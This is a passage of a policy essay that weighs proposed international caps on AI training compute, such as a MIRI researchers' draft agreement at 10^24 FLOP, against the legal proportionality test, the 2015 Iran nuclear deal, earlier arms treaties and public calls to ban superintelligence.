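Better methods alone have recently added much more than that. Even if automated research produced a thousandfold gain in a year without restraints, the plan would allow only about a twofold gain a year, less than the threefold gain from better methods. The slowdown would therefore require limits on research or a steady reduction in the size of training runs. Slowing research is one of the plan's stated aims. In that respect the plan isn't much lighter than the MIRI researchers' draft, although it starts from the current frontier and so would forbid much less at first.

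Carlsmith supports a similar approach, in which developers would need approval for each step up in capability. He doubts that governments could keep up a halt for several decades, because too many groups might be able to build dangerous AI, countries might leave the agreement after a change of leadership, and inspectors would struggle to verify a research ban. If a halt might end early, he thinks the main priority should be safety research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. Under a low cap, that research would have to use old models and small new ones unless the Technical Body granted an exemption.

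Scher and colleagues call relying on AI to solve the alignment problem an irresponsible gamble. They argue that the first human-level systems may be too weak to solve it quickly, and that stronger systems, which might succeed, would be more dangerous to build. A slow approach would also end in disaster if a dangerous step looked as safe as the ones before it. Carlsmith accepts that approving steps one at a time may be too complicated at first, and that a complete halt could still be worthwhile if further progress were dangerous enough.

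### Waiting for a dangerous capability

The lightest of these rules would not restrict training until a test showed that some model had a particular dangerous ability, and would then halt further training everywhere. Before the halt, it would forbid no harmless models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists abilities that such proposals might test for, including deception, cyberattacks and AI development.

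Scher and colleagues at MIRI say they would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, if anyone could predict that with confidence. The dispute is therefore about whether a capability test can give enough warning.

They think it can't. Their answer to "Why not wait and pause later?" is that delay would make a halt harder. Governments would have to control the use of any dangerous models already trained. More chips would have spread around the world by then, making them harder to track. Governments may also have built large secret facilities, which the authors think probably didn't exist in 2025.

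Carlsmith makes the main opposing argument, that governments should prepare the means to stop AI development and then use them if stronger evidence shows that they need to. He expects political support for restraint to grow as AI starts to change people's lives and the evidence of danger becomes more direct. He also thinks AI could help with the monitoring. Preparing early answers part of the MIRI researchers' case, because a government that tracked chips from the start would be much better able to halt training later. It doesn't solve the problem of a dangerous model that already exists.

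Since the MIRI researchers wrote their draft, monitoring seems to have improved in some ways. Anthropic's automated screening of its own agents suggests that large-scale monitoring of running models is possible when a company cooperates. Testing has become harder in at least one respect, because models are becoming too capable for the existing tests, and a test that every new model passes can't show which one is dangerous.

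A rule triggered by an AI's capabilities also needs to define them precisely. The MIRI researchers' own warning sign is AI that can "substantially" automate AI development, but they don't put a number on "substantially", so readers couldn't tell from Anthropic's report on its automated research whether AI had reached that point.

A government could avoid that problem by choosing a number in advance. For example, it could order a halt when the productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues estimated reached the midpoint between its current level and the level at which AI research would keep accelerating by itself. But their estimate of the current level comes largely from what AI engineers say about their own work, so the companies with the most to lose from a halt would supply the evidence for one.

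## Is a wide ban legitimate when its stated aim is narrow?

Courts in Germany, Canada, the European Union and many other places use the proportionality test to decide whether a law restricts people more than its purpose can justify. The test has four steps, and a law must pass all of them. First, the government's aim must be legitimate. The law must then be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder law would work equally well. Finally, its burdens must not be excessive compared with the good it does.

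Courts are unlikely to review the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI itself, but they could review the national laws that put it into effect. The proportionality test also helps organise the argument about a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues appeal to the same idea when they call their measures "proportionate to the risks".

### Laws that knowingly forbid harmless acts

A law can be proportionate even if it forbids many harmless acts. In 2006, British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and airports soon stopped passengers from taking liquids through security in containers larger than 100 millilitres. Almost every bottle they confiscated held something like water or shampoo. Security staff knew that, but they couldn't quickly tell harmless liquids from explosives. Some airports have relaxed the limit since buying scanners that can tell the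 difference.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar problem in *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013). Britain had banned all political advertising on television to stop rich groups from buying influence. A small animal-rights group complained that its advert was no threat to democracy. The court acknowledged that a general ban might be hard on some harmless groups, but accepted it because judging each advertiser separately could lead to abuse and many disputes. It upheld the ban by nine votes to eight, partly because Parliament had examined it carefully.

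A wide preventive ban with a narrow aim is easiest to defend when officials can't identify the harmful cases in time and the people who adopted it knew how much it would forbid.

### Applying the test to the cap

Preventing human extinction is a legitimate aim. To be suitable, a law only has to contribute to its aim, and whether the cap would do so depends on who adopts it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The cap would therefore barely help as a purely national law. As part of a global agreement it would be suitable, even though better training methods would weaken it.

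Necessity is harder to show. A cap of 10^27 FLOP with the same limits on research would forbid far less, though at recent rates of algorithmic progress it would shorten the delay by two and a half to six years. Judges compare a law only with alternatives that work as well, so the result depends on the stated aim. If the aim is the longest possible delay, the lower cap is necessary almost by definition, because no higher cap is as effective. But the same reasoning would make a cap of 10^22 FLOP necessary too. If the aim is to keep the risk of superintelligence acceptably low, supporters have to show that the higher cap would leave too much risk, and nobody can yet measure that.

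Normally, a government that imposes a restriction has to justify it. But the MIRI researchers would keep the limit low until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which in effect puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to train larger models.

The airport argument also supports capping general-purpose language models better than it supports capping specialized ones. Before training, inspectors can't tell which general-purpose model will turn out to be dangerous, just as airport staff couldn't tell which bottle was. But a model trained only on DNA sequences, such as Evo 2, predictably won't learn to do AI research, so capping it is necessary only if the Technical Body can't grant exemptions reliably.

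The last step is to weigh the burdens, which include more than the loss of useful AI. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that if companies continue as they are, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a worse threat to freedom. As safeguards, they suggest shared control between countries, narrowly defined powers and openness. Large data centres could also stay in private hands, and the American government would have to compensate owners if it seized their chips.

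Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these measures. It would certainly justify a very strong measure. But to defend a cap of 10^24 FLOP in particular, they would need to say how much of that 10% a thousandfold lower cap removes. Removing one percentage point would be worth a great deal, but if the research ban alone would prevent nearly all the danger, the lower cap adds large burdens for little benefit.

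### The nuclear deal with Iran

The closest precedent for the cap is the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers. Iran promised never to seek nuclear weapons, and the other countries agreed to lift sanctions. The deal also restricted work that can be entirely peaceful. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope U-235. Power stations usually need uranium with 3% to 5% U-235, and a bomb needs about 90%. The deal limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67% for fifteen years.

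Like the MIRI researchers' cap, this limit was well below what already existed. Iran had previously enriched uranium to 20% (Sullivan 2026, *Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump*). Uranium enriched to 10% wouldn't have made a practical bomb, but the deal forbade it anyway, to lengthen breakout time.

For Iran, breakout time meant the time needed to produce enough enriched uranium for one weapon. Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues (2015), in *Parsing the Iran Deal*, report that the deal would raise it from two or three months to twelve, for ten years. The calculation is roughly:

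breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ work the centrifuges do per month

A centrifuge is a spinning machine that separates U-235 from heavier uranium. The deal limited Iran to 6,104 installed centrifuges, down from about 19,000. If all of them worked equally fast, this cut alone would roughly triple the breakout time, to between six and nine months.

The deal cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, which increased the enrichment work left to make a bomb. Most of that work comes early. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), an infographic from an American nonprofit, says that getting from natural uranium to 5% takes 70% of the effort. If a plant needed a year to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium, it would need less than four months starting with enough uranium at 5%. The purity limit would therefore have achieved little if Iran had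 kept a large stock just below it. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) accordingly attributes the twelve months to a combination of restrictions.

Those restrictions also covered research. Iran accepted strict eight-year limits on developing better centrifuges and agreed to do no research that could contribute to a nuclear explosive. The MIRI researchers' agreement similarly combines limits on training, hardware and research.

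The deal shows that governments will accept a wide restriction for a narrow purpose, and that such a restriction can be reasonable. But it differs from a cap on AI training in several ways, most importantly that scientists understand how to make a bomb. The Belfer Center's *The Iran War* explains that physical laws determine how much work an enrichment task takes. Negotiators could therefore choose a breakout time of a year and calculate how many centrifuges to allow.

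Nobody can do this for superintelligence, because nobody knows how much training it would take. The MIRI researchers calculated that sixteen hidden H100 chips would take two years to reach the cap. Getting from the cap to superintelligence could take much longer, or very little time if someone found a better method.

The two plans also treat existing stocks differently. Iran had to dilute its surplus uranium or send it abroad, which cut its stock by 98% according to the American government. The MIRI researchers would leave every existing model in use, including those trained with hundreds of times more compute than the cap allows. If such models can help with AI research, they resemble a stock of partly enriched uranium, because much of the work is already done. The limit on post-training would make them harder to improve.

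Iran also gave up less that was useful than AI companies would under a cap. Uranium enriched to 3.67% is suitable for power stations, and the deal promised Iran fuel at market prices for a research reactor in Tehran that needed a higher level. A company that wanted a better language model than the cap allowed would have no such supplier.

Iran agreed to the limits in return for large benefits. Under the agreement, its nuclear measures are "voluntary" and shouldn't set a precedent for other countries. The MIRI researchers' limits would also need the consent of the United States and China, but a country that refused could face export controls, sanctions and, eventually, force.

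People who agree on a narrow aim can still disagree about how wide a restriction should be. Those who wanted to prevent an Iranian bomb disagreed about how much to forbid, even though the physics was settled. Perkovich and colleagues noted that Iran would keep more enrichment capacity than its practical needs had so far justified. The Cipher Brief's *Don’t Permit Iran to Enrich Uranium* argues that Iran shouldn't enrich at all, since it could buy reactor fuel from Russia, France and others.

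### What happened when the deal broke down

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although Iran had been complying, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. By December 2020, its breakout time, the time needed to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, had fallen to about three or four months. Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20% in 2021 and later reached 60%, according to Ynetnews' *Trump claims nuclear deal exit stopped Iran bomb, but facts say otherwise*.

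A change of government in Washington or Beijing could end an AI agreement just as quickly. The MIRI researchers' draft would require a country to give up its large chip clusters before leaving, but it is hard to see who could enforce that against the United States or China.

The limits also went out of date. After the war of 2026, the United States and Iran agreed to negotiate again. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) warns against measuring a new deal by the 2015 terms, because Iran's nuclear programme has changed so much. It proposes judging the deal by whether the new limits significantly lengthen the time Iran needs to build a bomb, and whether inspectors could detect cheating early enough for others to respond.

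An AI cap could face the same questions, though breakout time is of limited use even for uranium. According to NTI's *Nuclear 101*, a country trying to build a bomb probably wouldn't plan around breakout time. The measure is more useful to the countries that would have to react.

### The precedents the MIRI researchers cite

Scher and colleagues also compare their cap with older arms treaties. They caution that a precedent shows a measure is politically possible, not that it would work for AI. The treaties also differ in how closely their restrictions matched their aims.

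The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991 made countries give up large warships and nuclear warheads, the same weapons the treaties were meant to limit. We therefore can't use either treaty to judge how many harmless things a government may forbid.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a better match. It forbade underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The largest American underground test, in 1971, had been roughly thirty times as powerful. The limit was meant to hinder the development of larger warheads that could destroy a city, though the underground tests themselves did not. Like a cap on AI training, it restricted a step on the way to the danger. But governments had been building and testing such warheads for decades, and knew what a large test was for.

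Governments have also dealt with uncertainty by forbidding less. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The ban on blinding laser weapons is even narrower, covering only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues point out that this ban doesn't try to stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident. They want a broader rule for superintelligence because even one accident could be fatal.

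The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 instead bans chemicals by purpose. A water company may keep large amounts of chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, but keeping it for that use is illegal. Inspectors check whether the type and amount of a chemical fit the purpose its owner claims. The rule leaves ordinary industry largely free but still covers new poisons that nobody has listed.

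Miotti drew partly on this convention for the treaty he proposed in 2023, but his treaty would have banned AI trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, whatever its purpose. The MIRI researchers likewise presume that an unauthorised training run above their limits is meant to create superintelligence.

A rule based on purpose would work well for a model that designs proteins, because its developers could show inspectors the data, but it would work badly for general-purpose models. A company training one may honestly intend to sell an office assistant and still produce something dangerous, whereas a water company can't unknowingly make a chemical weapon. The MIRI researchers therefore have a good reason to use a limit that ignores purpose for these models, though it doesn't establish what the limit should be.

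| Agreement | What it was meant to prevent | What it restricted | Could governments judge the danger of what they restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | A race to build large warships | Large warships | Yes |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Larger nuclear warheads | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Mostly |
| START, 1991 | Growth of long-range nuclear arsenals | Warheads, missiles and bombers | Yes |
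| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons | Toxic chemicals held for use as weapons | Yes |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | An Iranian bomb | Enrichment above 3.67%, centrifuges, uranium stocks and some research | Yes |
| MIRI researchers' draft, 2025 | Superintelligence | Training above 10^24 FLOP, chip clusters and some research | No |

### What people agreed to when they called for a ban

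A ban on superintelligence sounds much narrower than a ban on training models with a five-hundredth of Grok 4's compute. A campaigner could win support for the first and then claim it as support for the second. This would be mislabelling, and it would weaken the defence of a preventive rule, because its supporters wouldn't have known how much it would forbid.

The best-known public appeal is the October 2025 statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists widely agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

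The statement gives no compute limit and doesn't mention existing models. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and says AI tools could bring unprecedented health and prosperity. Someone could reasonably sign the statement while expecting companies to keep releasing better chatbots.

The Future of Life Institute's list of signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon, seven former members of Congress and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of them may want to stop nearly all large training runs, while others may object only to a final step that they believe is years away.

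One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as a call for "superintelligence research to stop" and for a global ban instead of a temporary pause. So at least one signatory expected it to restrict research. But even on that reading, it is unclear which research would have to stop or how large a model could be.

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would ban superintelligence by capping training at 10^27 FLOP. The MIRI researchers would set the cap a thousand times lower. Both plans fit the statement's wording, so signing it isn't evidence of support for either cap.

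The institute's open letter of March 2023 was more specific, asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Signatories could use GPT-4, so they could see roughly where the line was. But GPT-4's training took about 21 times as much compute as the MIRI researchers would allow, and the restrictions they have in mind would last for decades.

Polls leave a similar gap. Greg Colbourn, commenting on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), quotes a survey in which only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development" and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. The first result is compatible with wanting only safety tests. The second shows strong support for the aim of all three plans, but it doesn't measure what people would give up to achieve it.

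By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. A lawmaker could want such regulation and still think that requiring a licence for every training run above 10^25 FLOP goes too far.

A pollster would have to describe a low cap to find out whether people support it. The pollster might ask whether governments should forbid companies to train new models with as much computing power as today's chatbots needed, even if chatbots then improved very little for decades. Many people might still say yes, but their answers could differ a lot from their answers about superhuman AI.

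### How the plans can answer

The MIRI researchers can fairly reply that they don't hide what they propose. They say in their paper's abstract that the agreement would restrict the scale of training, and in their commentary that the cap is "low enough that some AI models trained today would exceed it". ControlAI and Aguirre publish their numbers too. Anyone who read one of these plans would see that it affected more than some future machine.

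Defenders of these plans can also argue that people who want a result should accept whatever is needed to achieve it. Someone who opposed an Iranian bomb could leave the 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment to nuclear experts. This is a good argument if experts agree that the restriction is necessary. But experts disagree about what is needed to prevent superintelligence, and even the three plans set caps a thousandfold apart. So people who support a ban on superintelligence haven't necessarily agreed to any particular cap.

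The charge of mislabelling is therefore weak against the plans themselves, but stronger when someone uses the October statement to show public support for them. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues mention the tens of thousands of people who signed the statement, then say that they are describing "what such a prohibition could look like in practice". This is accurate, because "could" presents their draft as one possible version, but a reader might still think that all those people had endorsed something like it.

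The draft and the statement also differ on how a ban should end. The signatories want strong public support before anyone lifts it, but the MIRI researchers don't include public approval in their suggested conditions. They could add it if they want to rely on the statement.

### Other reasons for the same cap

A low cap might have other benefits, such as limiting the misuse of AI, slowing job losses and reducing tension between rival countries. Scher and colleagues write that "others may support a halt even if they are not concerned with misalignment". Supporting a halt for these other reasons isn't dishonest, since people often vote for the same law for different reasons.

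But extra reasons can change what a law is for. In 1974 the United States limited drivers to 55 miles per hour to save oil. The limit stayed for more than a decade after the oil crisis passed, partly because people believed it saved lives. A cap on AI training could also outlast its first purpose. Scher and colleagues expect that world leaders would want at least several years for these other problems even if researchers solved alignment quickly. During those years, governments would be banning a superintelligence that researchers already knew how to make safe.

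Each extra aim also has to justify the cap's particular level, and none does so easily.

Job losses are a poor reason for a cap on AI training, because companies could go on replacing workers with existing models. Governments could also help workers more directly, through taxes, retraining or rules about dismissals.

The case for a cap is mixed when the aim is to prevent misuse. A cap would stop criminals from getting more capable new models, but they could still use the strongest ones already released. Some dangerous biological models might also be small enough to train legally. Controls on access and on dangerous data would target these threats with less effect on other AI.

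Reducing international tension is a better reason for an agreement, since rivals who can check on each other have less reason to race. That benefit comes mostly from a limit both sides can verify, so a cap of 10^27 FLOP could provide much of it and would be easier to verify than a lower one.

These benefits still count in the last step of the proportionality test, where they make the cap's burdens look less excessive, but they do little to show that a cap of 10^24 FLOP is necessary. The MIRI researchers' strongest reason for such a low cap is to stop AI from automating AI research, which is much more closely related to superintelligence than unemployment or misuse is. The October statement doesn't mention automated AI research either, so campaigners who rely on this reason would have to explain it to the public separately.

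Supporters could instead say openly that they want to halt large-scale AI training for several reasons, chiefly to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre does something like this when he argues against human-level AI partly because of its effects on jobs and power. Stating all the reasons would answer the charge of mislabelling, but the plan would no longer aim only at superintelligence, and supporters would have to show that a halt is also a reasonable response to each of the other problems.
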